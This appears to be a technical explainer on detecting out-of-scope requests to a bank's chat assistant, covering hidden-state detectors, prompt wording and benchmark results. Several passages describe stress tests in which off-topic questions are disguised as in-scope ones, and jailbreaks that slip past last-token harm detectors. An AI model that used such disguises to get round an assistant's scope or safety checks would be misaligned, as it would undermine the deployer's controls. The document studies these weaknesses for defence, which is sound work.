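A bank that uses a chat model probably won't change the model's weights, but it may rewrite the system prompt many times. Each rewrite changes the hidden states that the same customer sentence produces, so a detector that reads them can get better or worse even when the model and the customers stay the same.

### How an instruction reaches the last token

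In LLaMA and similar models, each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it. If $h_t^{(\ell)}$ is the hidden state of token $t$ after layer $\ell$, then

$$h_t^{(\ell)} = F_\ell\bigl(h_1^{(\ell-1)}, \dots, h_t^{(\ell-1)}\bigr).$$

An instruction or question can therefore change the vector of every word in the customer's sentence, but only if it comes before the sentence. A detector that reads the state at the end of the sentence would give the same score with or without a question after it.

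The last token of a templated input comes after everything else. Its vector can depend on the system prompt, the customer's sentence, any question, their order, and the markers that close the user's turn. The token itself is the same for every customer, so whatever distinguishes one request from another at that position has come from earlier tokens through attention. Training has taught the model to collect there what it needs to predict the next token, and the prompt affects what that token is likely to be. Here are four ways to present the balance request:

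| Input | What the bank adds to "What is in my bank accounts?" | What the model has to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Bare text | Nothing | Whatever might follow the sentence in a document |
| Plain template | The headings "Input" and "Output" | Some output, of an unstated kind |
| Task question | "What does this customer want to do?" | A description of the customer's aim |
| Class list | "Answer with one of these: transfer money, pay a bill, report a lost card." | One of three names, none of which fits |

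Liu and colleagues used the plain template to fine-tune LLaMA. With a chat model, all four versions can go inside the user's turn, followed by the markers that cue the model to start a reply.

A task question should make the last vector represent the customer's aim more strongly, and perhaps her spelling or politeness less. The effect of a class list is harder to predict. The list tells the model which requests are supported, but it also limits the model to three answers, all of them wrong for the balance request. If the model picks "transfer money", the vector for the balance request may move towards those of real transfer requests, and the detector could miss it. Adding "none" to the list might instead move unsupported requests away from supported ones, because the unsupported requests would then share a separate answer.

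### When a prompt adds the same vector to every request

The simplest effect a prompt could have is to add one fixed vector to every request. Suppose two requests have the vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), which are at right angles and so have a cosine similarity of 0. An instruction adds (0, 0, 2) to both. Their similarity becomes

$$\frac{(1,0,2)\cdot(0,1,2)}{\sqrt{5}\,\sqrt{5}} = \frac{4}{5} = 0.8.$$

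The difference between the two vectors is still (1, −1, 0), and Mahalanobis distance depends only on such differences. If the bank encodes its ID examples with the same instruction, every class mean also moves by (0, 0, 2) and the spread around the means stays the same. The shift therefore cancels. It also cancels for cosine similarity if the detector first subtracts the average ID vector from every vector, because that average moves too.

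Without that subtraction, a shared shift can change which requests look suspicious. In the earlier example, the stored request at (4, 0) had a cosine similarity of 1 to the request at (12, 0) and 0.89 to the one at (4, 2). Adding a third coordinate of 10 to all three vectors changes these similarities to 0.88 and 0.98. The second request is now more similar to the stored one than the first is, which could raise or lower the AUROC depending on which of the two is OOD.

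*Metric Choice Determines Semantic Geometry in LLM Hidden States* found something similar in real models. Euclidean distances between the hidden states of different prompts mostly reflected a growth in vector length across layers that all the prompts shared. Differences in topic became visible with cosine distance on centred vectors. Centring takes almost no computation, so it is worth trying for any deployer who uses cosine distance.

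Real prompts also change the vectors in ways that depend on the text. A class list may push "I need to send some cash to my sister" towards one answer and "My electricity bill is due" towards another. A constant shift cancels out when a Mahalanobis detector calculates distances, but these changes don't, so only they could improve the detector.

### Why the ID examples need the same prompt

The shift cancels only if the stored ID examples and the new requests use the same prompt. The earlier "transfer money" class has mean (4, 0) and covariance diag(4, 0.25). Suppose a new prompt moves every vector by (0, 3), and the bank uses it for customers' requests but keeps the old stored vectors.

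A valid request that would have been at the mean is now at (4, 3), and its squared distance is $3^2/0.25 = 36$. An OOD request that would have been at (4, −3), also with a squared distance of 36, is now at the old mean and has a distance of 0. Any threshold that accepts the valid request therefore also accepts the OOD request.

The bank should therefore encode its ID examples again whenever the prompt changes. This takes one pass through the model per example and no training. Smaller changes can matter too, such as a new date in the system prompt or earlier messages in the conversation. If the stored examples are all single requests under an old date, a detector might flag a customer's third message partly because other messages come before it.

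### Asking whether a statement is true

One plausible hypothesis is that a task question, such as asking what the customer wants, spreads requests out by their aims, which would help to detect new classes. The same question might compress differences in writing style, so the detector could miss background shift. The bank might welcome that, because Li and colleagues' detector readily flagged paraphrases of supported requests, but a deployer who wants to catch unfamiliar kinds of text would not.

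The most detailed measurements come from a different task, judging whether statements are true. *Prompt-Guided Internal States for Hallucination Detection of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) used true and false statements on six topics, such as "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba". Each detector was trained on Llama 2 7B Chat's last-token representations for one topic and tested on the other five. The input was either the bare statement or the question "Does the statement '[statement]' accurately reflect the truth?"

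One detector places each vector along the line from the average vector for false statements to the average vector for true ones. The other is a small neural network. The table gives their average accuracy, where guessing would get about 50%.

| Detector and layer | Bare statement | With the question |
|---|---|---|
| Line between averages, final layer | 55.7% | 75.2% |
| Neural network, final layer | 65.6% | 77.4% |
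| Line between averages, middle layer | 51.7% | 79.2% |
| Neural network, middle layer | 57.7% | 79.4% |

Adding the question raised accuracy by 12 to 28 percentage points. Across ten different wordings, the simpler detector's accuracy at the final layer ranged from 69% to 77%, so the wording mattered, but much less than having a question at all. The model's probabilities for "Yes" and "No" gave the right answer only 62% of the time, so its hidden states held information that its immediate answer did not reflect.

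To explain the gain, Zhang, Yu and colleagues measured how much of the variation between statements lies along the direction that separates true from false. Let $\theta$ be the average vector of the true statements minus that of the false ones, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of all the statements. The share is

$$R = \frac{\theta^\top \Sigma\, \theta}{\lVert\theta\rVert^2\,\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)},$$

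where $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the total variance. Averaged over the topics, $R$ was 7% for bare statements and between 9% and 15% with the ten questions. The directions also became more alike across topics. With a similar question, the cosine similarity between the directions for cities and inventions rose from 0.25 to 0.85, which helps to explain why detectors carried over better from one topic to another.

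They recommend choosing the wording with the highest $R$, and report a correlation of 0.77 between $R$ and accuracy. That figure includes an eleventh data point, the bare statements, which is far below the ten questions on both measures. Without it, their numbers give a correlation of about 0.56, so $R$ is a weaker guide to the best wording than you would expect from the reported figure. Calculating $R$ also requires labelled examples from both sides of the boundary, and the bank may have no OOD requests when it sets up its detector.

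These results support the first half of the hypothesis, since the question did concentrate the hidden states on what it asked about. But detection is easier for a detector trained on both true and false statements than for one trained only on supported requests, so the gain for OOD detection could be much smaller.

The evidence for the second half is weaker. Even with the best question, 85% of the variance lay in other directions, so a change of style could still show up there. A smaller style signal also wouldn't necessarily affect a Mahalanobis detector. If the question halved the style coordinate of every vector, the spread of the ID examples in that coordinate would halve too, and the distances would stay the same. Cosine distance doesn't adjust for spread, so it would be more affected.

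Some evidence suggests that a question reduces the influence of a sentence's form, at least on a trained detector. When Zhang, Yu and colleagues trained the neural network on affirmative statements and tested it on negated ones, its accuracy was 49% without the question and 73% with it. For pairs of statements joined by "or", accuracy rose only from 50% to 53%. These tests changed only the grammar of short, plainly written sentences, so they don't show whether a detector would still detect a formal letter or a product review.

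### Asking about safety

*Maybe I Should Not Answer That, but* (Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues, 2025) compared classifiers and prompting techniques for detecting harmful requests. It found that a detector using only the last token's final hidden state recognised harmful requests well and raised few false alarms on harmless ones. This isn't OOD detection either, because the detector learns from examples of safe and harmful requests.

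Adding a question about safety may help less than adding the question about truth did. A chat model has to detect whether a request is harmful before it can refuse it, so the last token may contain this information without a prompt. The model has less need to classify a bare statement about Aruba as true or false. A question has little room to help where the bare text already gives a clear signal. On Zhang, Yu and colleagues' topic of general facts, the neural network was 76% accurate on bare statements and 75% accurate with the question.

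Later work by the same group, *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes* (2025), is consistent with this. Its detector classifies a request by its Mahalanobis distances from the average safe request and the average harmful one, combined over several layers. Performance is measured by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged requests that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful requests that the detector flags). Averaged over eight datasets, F1 for OLMo 2 7B was 80.0 with the base model, 89.6 after instruction tuning and 90.2 after preference training with DPO. The instruct versions of Llama 8B and Mistral 7B also scored about ten points higher than their base versions.

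These comparisons of base models with their own chat versions suggest that chat training makes harmful requests easier to recognise from the hidden states when the detector has labelled examples of both classes. If only the chat models received a template, part of the gain could come from the format.

A chat model also needs to represent what a customer wants in order to reply, so intent detection may be closer to the safety case than to the truth case, and adding a task question may help little. This is a conjecture based on other tasks. The class list could still help, because a request alone doesn't indicate which services the bank offers.

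### Prompts that ask for one word

Researchers on sentence embeddings (vectors that represent a sentence's meaning) have studied the wording of such prompts in more detail. They usually test whether similar sentences get similar vectors. A cosine detector relies on the same comparison, although these tests don't measure OOD detection itself.

*Scaling Sentence Embeddings with Large Language Models* (2023) introduced a widely used prompt, *This sentence: "[text]" means in one word: "*, which ends with an opening quotation mark. As *Token Prepending* (2024) explains, the embedding is the last layer's hidden state at that mark. The next token should be a single word that sums up the sentence, so the model has to encode the sentence's overall meaning at that position.

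Small changes in wording can have large effects. The paper that introduced the prompt also reports that, with BERT, changing one word of a template without changing its meaning cut the correlation on a standard similarity test from 73.4 to 33.9 out of 100. A chat model may be less sensitive, because BERT fills in a blank and can use the text on both sides of it.

*Out-of-the-Box Conditional Text Embeddings from Large Language Models* (2025) tested generative models on how similar texts are in a named respect, which is closer to what a task question asks for. The following prompts all make the same request, with the text and the respect filled in.

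| Wording | Correlation |
|---|---|
| This text: "…" means in one word with respect to … | 25.1 |
| This text: "…" means in one word in terms of … | 28.2 |
| Express this text "…" in terms of … in one word | 33.1 |
| Express this text "…" in one word in terms of … | 37.3 |

The last two prompts contain the same words in a different order. A deployer who tries one wording of a task question and sees no improvement has therefore learned little about task questions in general.

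Other researchers have changed the prompt in larger ways. *Simple Techniques for Enhancing Sentence Embeddings in Generative Language Models* (2024) adds either the words "After thinking step by step" or a reminder that a sentence's main subjects and actions usually carry its essence. *LLMs are Also Effective Embedding Models* (2024) describes echo embeddings, a method that repeats the text and takes the vectors from the second copy. Every token in that copy can attend to the entire first copy, so even the vectors for its early words can reflect how the sentence ends.

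*Meta-Task Prompting Elicits Embeddings from Large Language Models* (2024) uses prompts for several tasks. The bank could similarly run each request through two prompts, one about the customer's aim and one about the kind of text, and keep a separate set of ID vectors for each. This would let it detect both new classes and new styles, but each request would take two passes through the model.

### Prompts in OOD intent detection

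*Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs* (2024) describes the method closest to the class list in the bank's example. The prompt lists only the supported intents, with no out-of-scope option, and the model picks one. The detector then compares the request's vector at the last prompt token with the vectors of training examples that have that intent, encoded in a similar way.

If the model picks "transfer money" for the balance request, the detector only has to check in the second step whether the request resembles real transfer requests. According to the paper, the method can improve out-of-scope detection with instruct models, whether or not the developer has fine-tuned them on the intents. But the paper compares the two-step method with a baseline, so the results can't show how the class list alone affects the vectors.

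*Prompt-Based Out-of-Distribution Intent Detection* (Chow and Lam, 2025) uses prompts to create synthetic OOD examples, from which the model learns what to reject. The method, which also uses a decision boundary that adapts to the data, matched or beat the best existing methods in nine settings across three datasets. The prompts are part of the training, so the bank can learn little from this result about what would happen if it reworded the system prompt of a trained chat model.

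A brief search found no OOD test that varies only the prompt given to a chat model, though one may well exist. Such a test would keep the chat model's weights fixed and refit the detector for each input, extending the bottom row of the two-by-two design described earlier.

### Which layer and which token

The best layer to read can depend on the prompt. In Zhang, Yu and colleagues' results, the middle layer did worse than the final one on bare statements but better when the question was added. A deployer should therefore choose the prompt before comparing layers.

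The best layer can also depend on the model. *Efficient LLM Moderation* found no single layer that was best for every model and dataset. The middle layers mattered most in Mistral and the final layers in OLMo 2. The table shows the paper's average F1 for harmful requests with different choices of layer and token, all using Mahalanobis distance.

| Instruct model | Last token, last layer | Last token, several layers | Average over tokens, several layers |
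|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 86.3 | 88.3 | 86.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 84.2 | 87.6 | 84.2 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 89.4 | 90.2 | 88.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 85.4 | 86.0 | 83.5 |

Combining layers improved results for every model, by 0.6 to 3.4 points, and using the last token always worked better than averaging over tokens. The method learns each layer's weight from labelled safe and harmful requests. A bank with only supported requests couldn't learn weights this way, but it could weight several layers equally.

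A detector that reads only the last token can still miss inputs it should flag. *Before the Last Token* trained such detectors on plainly harmful and harmless prompts and tested them on three instruction-tuned models. They missed many jailbreaks, even though earlier tokens in the user's message contained evidence that a detector could have used. A long message to the bank may pose a similar problem if it contains one unsupported request among several ordinary ones. The bank could also score the end of each sentence, but the class list can influence those scores only if it comes before the customer's message.

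Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before answering, so a detector can read the vector at the end of the reasoning instead of the end of the prompt. *Efficient LLM Moderation* found that this improved F1 by at most half a point for the Qwen3 models above 1.7 billion parameters. The service would also have to generate all of the reasoning first, so it could no longer reject a request early.

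## How well do chat models detect out-of-distribution text when asked?

A deployer who can't see a chat model's internals can still ask the model whether a request fits a supported class. In published tests, chat models did this fairly well when there were only a few classes. Most missed a large share of OOD requests when there were many classes, or when someone had disguised the request to look like a supported one.

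### From prompt to verdict

The bank first writes a prompt. *Beyond the Known* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) uses a four-part prompt for ChatGPT: an instruction to return the matching intent, or "unknown" if there is none; a list of the supported intents; the required answer format; and the customer's sentence. For conversations with several speakers, *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) also includes the preceding turns in the prompt.

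The model then writes an answer, and a program has to parse it. In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026) limit the answer to 20 tokens and always take the most probable next token. Their parser converts the answer to lower case, removes articles and punctuation, and accepts it only if the result exactly matches a class name.

Chat models sometimes give an answer that is neither a listed class nor "unknown". For example, a model might reply "check balance" to the customer who asks what is in her accounts, which describes her request well but isn't one of the listed classes. When Wang and colleagues listed all 150 CLINC150 intents and tested the dataset's own out-of-scope queries, ChatGPT gave such answers to about 8.5% of the test requests. Asked how many prime numbers there are between 0 and 100, it returned "math". The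 researchers count these answers as failures.

The bank could instead treat every unmatched answer as OOD. This would correctly flag "check balance", but it would also reject a valid transfer request if the model wrote "money transfer" instead of "transfer money". Choosing the closest listed name would fix the transfer error but might assign the balance request to a listed class. The choice also affects published results. If a model answers "unknown" to 40 of 100 OOD requests and invents a class for another 10, its detection rate is 40% or 50%, depending on whether the parser counts invented classes as OOD.

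### One decision, no ranking

A written verdict sorts requests into accepted and rejected, without ranking them within either group. Researchers can still calculate an AUROC from it. *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs* gives a request a score of 1 if the model names a listed intent and 0 otherwise. If the model accepts a share $a$ of ID requests and rejects a share $r$ of OOD requests, then counting ties as half gives

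$$\text{AUROC} = ar + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[a(1-r) + (1-a)r\bigr] = \frac{a+r}{2}.$$

An AUROC computed from accept-or-reject decisions is the average of two rates, the share of listed requests accepted and the share of unlisted requests rejected. Comparing it with the AUROC of a detector that ranks requests is unfair to the chat model. For example, the untuned LLaMA-7B distance detector had an AUROC of 0.896 on banking intents, but it rejected only 43% of unlisted requests at the threshold that accepted 95% of listed ones. Computed from those decisions alone, its AUROC would be (0.95 + 0.43)/2 = 0.69.

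It would be fairer to set the threshold so that the distance detector accepts the same share of valid requests as the chat model, and then compare how many OOD requests each rejects.

### What happens as the list grows

*Beyond the Known* was the first broad test of prompted OOD detection on intents. Wang and colleagues listed 25%, 50% or 75% of the intents from CLINC150 or Banking77 in the prompt and used requests from the remaining intents as OOD. In the zero-shot version, the prompt gave ChatGPT only the names of the listed intents. The table compares zero-shot ChatGPT with KNN-CL, a classifier fine-tuned on labelled ID requests. ID accuracy is the share of ID requests that received the right class.

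| Dataset, share of intents listed | ChatGPT: ID accuracy | ChatGPT: OOD detected | KNN-CL: ID accuracy | KNN-CL: OOD detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77, 25% | 73% | 39% | 78% | 92% |
| Banking77, 50% | 71% | 22% | 85% | 85% |
| Banking77, 75% | 63% | 16% | 86% | 85% |
| CLINC150, 25% | 81% | 58% | 85% | 94% |
| CLINC150, 50% | 82% | 37% | 89% | 92% |
| CLINC150, 75% | 75% | 33% | 88% | 92% |

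ChatGPT was passable at classifying requests but poor at detecting out-of-distribution ones. With three quarters of the banking intents listed, it assigned most of the unlisted requests to a listed intent. KNN-CL had an advantage in the comparison because it learned each intent from about 100 labelled examples, but this advantage matters much less for in-distribution accuracy than for detection.

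In these splits, listing more intents also leaves fewer to serve as OOD. Another experiment avoids this by keeping the number of OOD intents at 20 while varying the number listed. It also includes a few-shot version, in which the prompt gives up to five example requests beside each intent. The table gives the share of OOD requests detected; UniNL is another fine-tuned classifier.

| Listed intents | ChatGPT, names only | ChatGPT, five examples each | UniNL |
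|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 73% | 89% | 91% |
| 10 | 52% | 80% | 89% |
| 20 | 49% | 66% | 88% |
| 30 | 31% | 48% | 78% |
| 40 | 32% | 33% | 77% |

With five listed intents and five examples of each, ChatGPT performed about as well as the fine-tuned classifier, with slightly higher overall accuracy (89.1% against 88.4%). With 40 intents, it missed two thirds of the OOD requests.

Part of this decline comes from the task, because a longer list of the bank's intents is more likely to include one that resembles an unlisted request, which makes detection harder for any method. UniNL lost 14 percentage points between 5 and 40 intents for this reason or a similar one. ChatGPT lost 41 points when given only the intents' names, so it must have had some further difficulty. Wang and colleagues found that it also confused the listed intents with one another more often as the list grew, and they suggest that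 it understands the labels differently from the people who wrote them.

Their error cases support this. For example, the question "Can you tell me if my topup has been cancelled?" belonged to an unlisted intent, but ChatGPT assigned it to a listed one about the charge for topping up by bank transfer. A person who had read only the intent names might make the same mistake, because a name rarely shows exactly which questions an intent covers.

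With 40 intents, giving ChatGPT five examples of each raised its ID accuracy from 67% to 87%, the same as UniNL's. But detection rose from 32% to 46% with one example per intent, then fell to 33% with five. Wang and colleagues think that too many examples act as noise. Alternatively, the extra examples may have made ChatGPT more likely to choose a listed intent, which would raise ID accuracy and lower detection together. ChatGPT gave only one verdict per request, so we can't tell from the results which explanation is right.

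*Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs* confirmed the effect of list length with other models, in an experiment on 20 hand-written shopping intents. Increasing the number of listed intents from one to five made the language models worse at detecting OOD requests, and so did merging some intents into broader ones. Both changes hurt the language models more than they hurt a small fine-tuned sentence encoder.

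The number of classes isn't all that affects detection, though. The same researchers tested seven Claude and Mistral models on requests from real services. Mistral Large, the best detector on average, caught 60% of out-of-scope requests for a fantasy-cricket service with more than 50 intents, but only 27% in a shopping dataset with 13. A difference in the kind of text may have mattered more than the number of classes, because the shopping requests came from a question-and-answer forum while the examples in the prompt came from a shopping assistant.

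### Does fine-tuning explain ChatGPT's lead?

Wang and colleagues also gave the zero-shot prompt to five other models. They appear to have used the test with 20 listed intents, because ChatGPT's figures in this comparison are identical to its zero-shot results on that test.

| Model | ID accuracy | OOD detected |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 73.6% | 34.4% |
| text-davinci-003 | 79.0% | 30.8% |
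| Claude | 70.7% | 43.6% |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 67.0% | 44.0% |
| ChatGPT | 74.8% | 48.5% |
| GPT-4 | 87.5% | 49.5% |

GPT-4 was much better than ChatGPT at choosing among the listed intents, but its detection rate for OOD requests was only one point higher, so good classification evidently doesn't guarantee good detection.

The two text-davinci models, which the paper groups with GPT-3, detected the fewest OOD requests. Wang and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT did better because supervised fine-tuning (training on written examples of good answers) helped it follow instructions, but the comparison can't establish that this training caused the difference.

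The two text-davinci models may not differ in whether they were trained to follow human instructions. The paper itself describes both as members of InstructGPT, a family that OpenAI fine-tuned for that purpose.

The models also differ in other ways, and OpenAI has not published enough for outsiders to separate the causes. ChatGPT could have had different pretraining data, a different size, more conversational examples or different preference training. It may also have been more likely to answer "unknown" to any request. Compared with text-davinci-003, it detected 18 percentage points more of the OOD requests, but its accuracy on ID requests was 4 points lower. That trade looks favourable, but only a test at equal ID acceptance could show how much of the gain came from better detection.

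Meta released the base version of Llama-2-70B-Chat, so the researchers could have tested a matched pair with the same prompt and parser.

Ganesh and colleagues compared six matched pairs of base and instruct models on intent classification. Instruction tuning raised average accuracy in every pair, by 0.012 to 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of this gain may come from neater answers, because an exact-match parser marks a correct class name as wrong if the model adds a sentence after it. The study measures how well models choose among listed intents, and GPT-4's results are a reason not to assume that detection improves too.

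### Refusing instead of classifying

A deployed assistant often has a system prompt that describes a job instead of a list of classes, and it must help with requests that belong to the job and decline the rest. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2026) tested 20 open-weight and six closed models on this task in *OffTopicEval*, using 21 system prompts for assistants such as a bank helper and a medical appointment scheduler. Each prompt states what the assistant may and may not do, and includes a fallback reply and examples of answers and refusals.

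Refusing is a different task from classifying. A classifier can write "unknown" as easily as any other label, but an assistant that refuses has to withhold an answer it could give, and chat training generally rewards helpful answers. The assistant might represent a question as off topic and answer it anyway, or refuse a valid request for an unrelated reason, such as having no access to the customer's account. A refusal rate therefore measures both whether the assistant detects off-topic requests and how it responds to them. However, an assistant that accepts a request doesn't have to put it in the right class, as a classifier does.

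For each assistant, the researchers used 50 valid questions and 3,351 off-topic ones from MMLU, an exam also used in the calibration tests. They then had a Llama model disguise each off-topic question to suit the assistant. For example, a question about writing 8 and 2/4 as an improper fraction became part of a "compliance audit" of a customer's transaction. They also translated the questions into Chinese and Hindi. The table shows some of the English results.

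| Model | Valid questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |
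| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 25.5% | 1.6% |

Lei and colleagues conclude that even the strongest models are far from reliable. Their results support this better for the open-weight models than for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, although they report another disguise that GPT-5 and a Claude Opus model failed to detect. Mistral 24B was the best open-weight model on disguised questions in this table, but it also rejected more than a quarter of valid questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered nearly all the plain exam questions but refused most of the disguised ones, possibly because the disguise looked like an attempt at manipulation, though the paper doesn't test this.

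Most open-weight models refused more disguised questions in Hindi than in English. Qwen3 235B refused 29% in English, 40% in Chinese and 62% in Hindi. A higher refusal rate doesn't always mean better detection, since Mistral 24B accepted 73% of valid questions in English but 49% in Hindi. The separate rates are more informative here than the paper's combined score, the harmonic mean of acceptance and average refusal, because some of the combined scores don't match the formula. For Gemma 3 12B in Hindi, the paper reports 18.9, but applying the formula to its acceptance and refusal rates gives 54.5.

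Reasoning before the answer reduced refusals of plain off-topic questions in five of the seven Qwen3 sizes tested with and without it. The 32B model's refusal rate fell from 97% to 38%, but the 4B model's rose from 60% to 92%.

An earlier mistake in the conversation can also make a model less likely to refuse off-topic questions. The researchers let an HR assistant answer one disguised question, then sent it another off-topic question. With Llama 3.3 70B, refusals of plain questions fell from 99.6% to 53.0%. Mistral 24B still refused almost all the plain questions, but its refusals of disguised ones fell from 93% to 29%. Tests that use only opening messages could miss this effect.

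For a bank, the largest gap in *OffTopicEval* is its lack of near-OOD text. The plain questions are far-OOD for most of the assistants, and the disguised ones are versions of the same questions. Neither kind resembles an ordinary customer's request for her balance when the assistant only makes transfers.

### Reminding the model of its scope

Lei and colleagues tried two short additions to the end of the user's message. "P-ground" is an instruction to forget the preceding text, focus on the system prompt and then respond. "Q-ground" is an instruction to rewrite the question in its simplest form and respond to that, which should remove the disguise. Each cell below gives the share of valid questions accepted, then the share of disguised questions refused.

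| Model | No addition | Q-ground | P-ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% / 4.2% | 91.4% / 37.1% | 98.3% / 85.4% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% / 63.4% | 98.4% / 74.5% | 98.2% / 73.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7% / 37.3% | 81.9% / 70.6% | 56.6% / 93.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.7% / 18.2% | 92.7% / 19.5% | 37.1% / 69.3% |

With P-ground, Llama 3.3 70B's refusals of disguised questions rose by 81 points, from 4%, while its acceptance of valid questions hardly changed. P-ground adds no information about what the assistant supports, so the model could evidently distinguish most disguised questions from valid ones already. It originally refused so few mainly because it failed to apply the system prompt. A low refusal rate is therefore weak evidence that a model can't recognise OOD text.

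P-ground also made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Gemma 3 27B refuse many more valid questions. A bank using either model with this reminder would turn away a large share of its customers, so it should test any such reminder on valid requests first.

A deployer with access to the weights can also train the model to stay within its scope. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (2024) compared prompting with several kinds of training in three model families. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning worked best when the training data included many kinds of irrelevant requests. Circuit Breakers, a method developed for general alignment, did quite well when the data was less varied.

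### Results with newer models

*Beyond the Known* tested models from 2022 and 2023, and *OffTopicEval* tested models available by late 2025. A search for prompted OOD classification with models released in 2026 found no results, so current models may do better than either paper's figures.

*Beyond Single-Policy* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest recent evidence. It tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the policies of 30 invented companies in their system prompts. On requests that involved only one policy, the five models tested made errors in 2.4% to 4.2% of cases. On requests that involved several policies, the nine models' error rates ranged from 15.9% for GPT-5.5 to 49.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

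Some of the mixed requests required the model to answer a permitted part and leave out a restricted one. GPT-5.5 failed on 13% of these and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 21%. Liu, Hu and colleagues built the requests to expose mistakes, so these rates aren't estimates of failure in ordinary use. The automatic judge missed about 30% of the errors that human reviewers found in a sample, so the true rates on these requests are probably higher.

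This tests whether models follow policies, and its scoring doesn't show whether a model would label a whole request as OOD. But it includes requests that are only partly supported, which intent benchmarks leave out. For example, a customer might write, "Send £50 to my sister and tell me what I have left," to a bank's assistant that supports transfers but not balance enquiries. If the prompt allows only one class name or "unknown", there is no correct answer.

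## Which prompt choices matter when the model is asked?

A deployer can easily reword a prompt, but it is hard to tell whether the new wording is better. It might help the model distinguish supported requests from unsupported ones, or it might only make the model more likely to answer "none" whatever the request. Either change raises the share of OOD requests that the model detects.

### Rejecting more or judging better?

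Suppose the bank tests its prompts on 100 supported and 100 unsupported requests, and the model rates how well each request fits the class list.

| Fit with the list | Supported requests | Unsupported requests |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 75 | 20 |
| Moderate | 15 | 20 |
| Weak | 10 | 60 |

With prompt A, the model rejects only the weak fits. Prompt B sounds stricter, so the model rejects the moderate fits too. Prompt C explains what each class covers, which changes the judgements themselves. The numbers are invented:

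| Prompt | Supported: accepted / rejected | Unsupported: accepted / rejected | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 / 10 | 40 / 60 | 86% | 60% | 0.71 |
| B | 75 / 25 | 20 / 80 | 76% | 80% | 0.78 |
| C | 90 / 10 | 20 / 80 | 89% | 80% | 0.84 |

Here, rejecting an unsupported request counts as a correct detection when calculating precision and recall. With prompt B, the model rejects 20 more unsupported requests than with prompt A, but also 15 more valid ones, even though its assessment of each request is unchanged. F1 still rises, so a higher F1 doesn't prove better discrimination. With prompt C, the model rejects as many unsupported requests as with B, but no more valid ones than with A. An experimenter therefore also has to count rejected valid requests to distinguish better discrimination from a greater tendency to reject.

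### Asking for a class or asking about an outlier

*Prompting for the Unknown* (Grote, Hariharan and Weinhardt, 2026) compares an implicit and an explicit prompt. The implicit prompt shows example texts with their classes, asks which class a new text belongs to, and adds "If unsure, answer unknown." The explicit prompt labels the same examples "inlier" and asks whether the new text is "an outlier that differs in its intent". The answer to the explicit prompt contains no class, so the deployer needs a second prompt to get one.

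The paper tested four open-weight models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Llama 3.3 70B, on Banking77, CLINC150 and HWU64, an intent dataset with 64 classes. A fifth of the classes were unknown. The paper reports effect sizes, measured by the rank-biserial correlation, instead of average scores. The correlation is 1 when one prompt beats another in every matched run and 0 when neither has a consistent advantage. It therefore shows how consistent a difference is but not how large.

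Implicit prompts almost always had higher precision than explicit ones (0.98 to 1.00). The explicit prompt without OOD examples had higher recall than either implicit version (0.96 and 0.99) and higher F1 (0.93 and 0.96). Grote and colleagues suggest that asking about outliers makes the model more likely to answer "unknown", which increases both correct and false rejections. Prompt B makes this change to prompt A, and the higher F1 is consistent with their explanation.

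Going by the paper's sampling rules, about 38% of the CLINC150 test requests were OOD, so both prompts would have much lower precision at a bank where 1% of requests are OOD.

They also tried adding five random examples from unknown classes. On average, this made little difference to the implicit prompt. For the explicit prompt, the plotted effect sizes indicate that the examples raised precision and lowered recall, although one sentence in the paper contradicts this. Recall then no longer differed consistently from that of the implicit prompts, but precision was still lower. A change in how readily the model flags outliers can't explain similar recall with lower precision, so this prompt was probably a worse detector. One possible reason is that the model treats the examples as a class of their own, which the paper raises as a general risk. If the bank's examples of outliers were about weather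 and recipes, the model might look for more requests like those and accept the balance enquiry.

Grote and colleagues then compared the majority vote of the language models with that of three conventional few-shot classifiers.

| Requests | Both right | Only language models right | Only classifiers right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known classes | 84.6% | 8.3% | 1.7% | 5.4% |
| Unknown classes | 19.4% | 22.6% | 18.6% | 39.4% |

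The correlation between the language models' errors and the classifiers' errors was 0.50 on known classes and only 0.14 on unknown ones. The language models detected 42% of the unknown requests and the classifiers 38%, but at least one of the two groups detected 61%. Rejecting a request whenever either group does would therefore catch many more unknown requests, but it would also wrongly reject more known ones.

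### Offering "none of these"

If the prompt has no "none" option, a model that follows the instructions must choose a wrong class for an out-of-distribution text, and it may do so with high confidence. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) removed every correct choice from lists in three datasets. Without a "none of the above" option, the models' mean confidence in their choices was still between 0.49 and 0.87.

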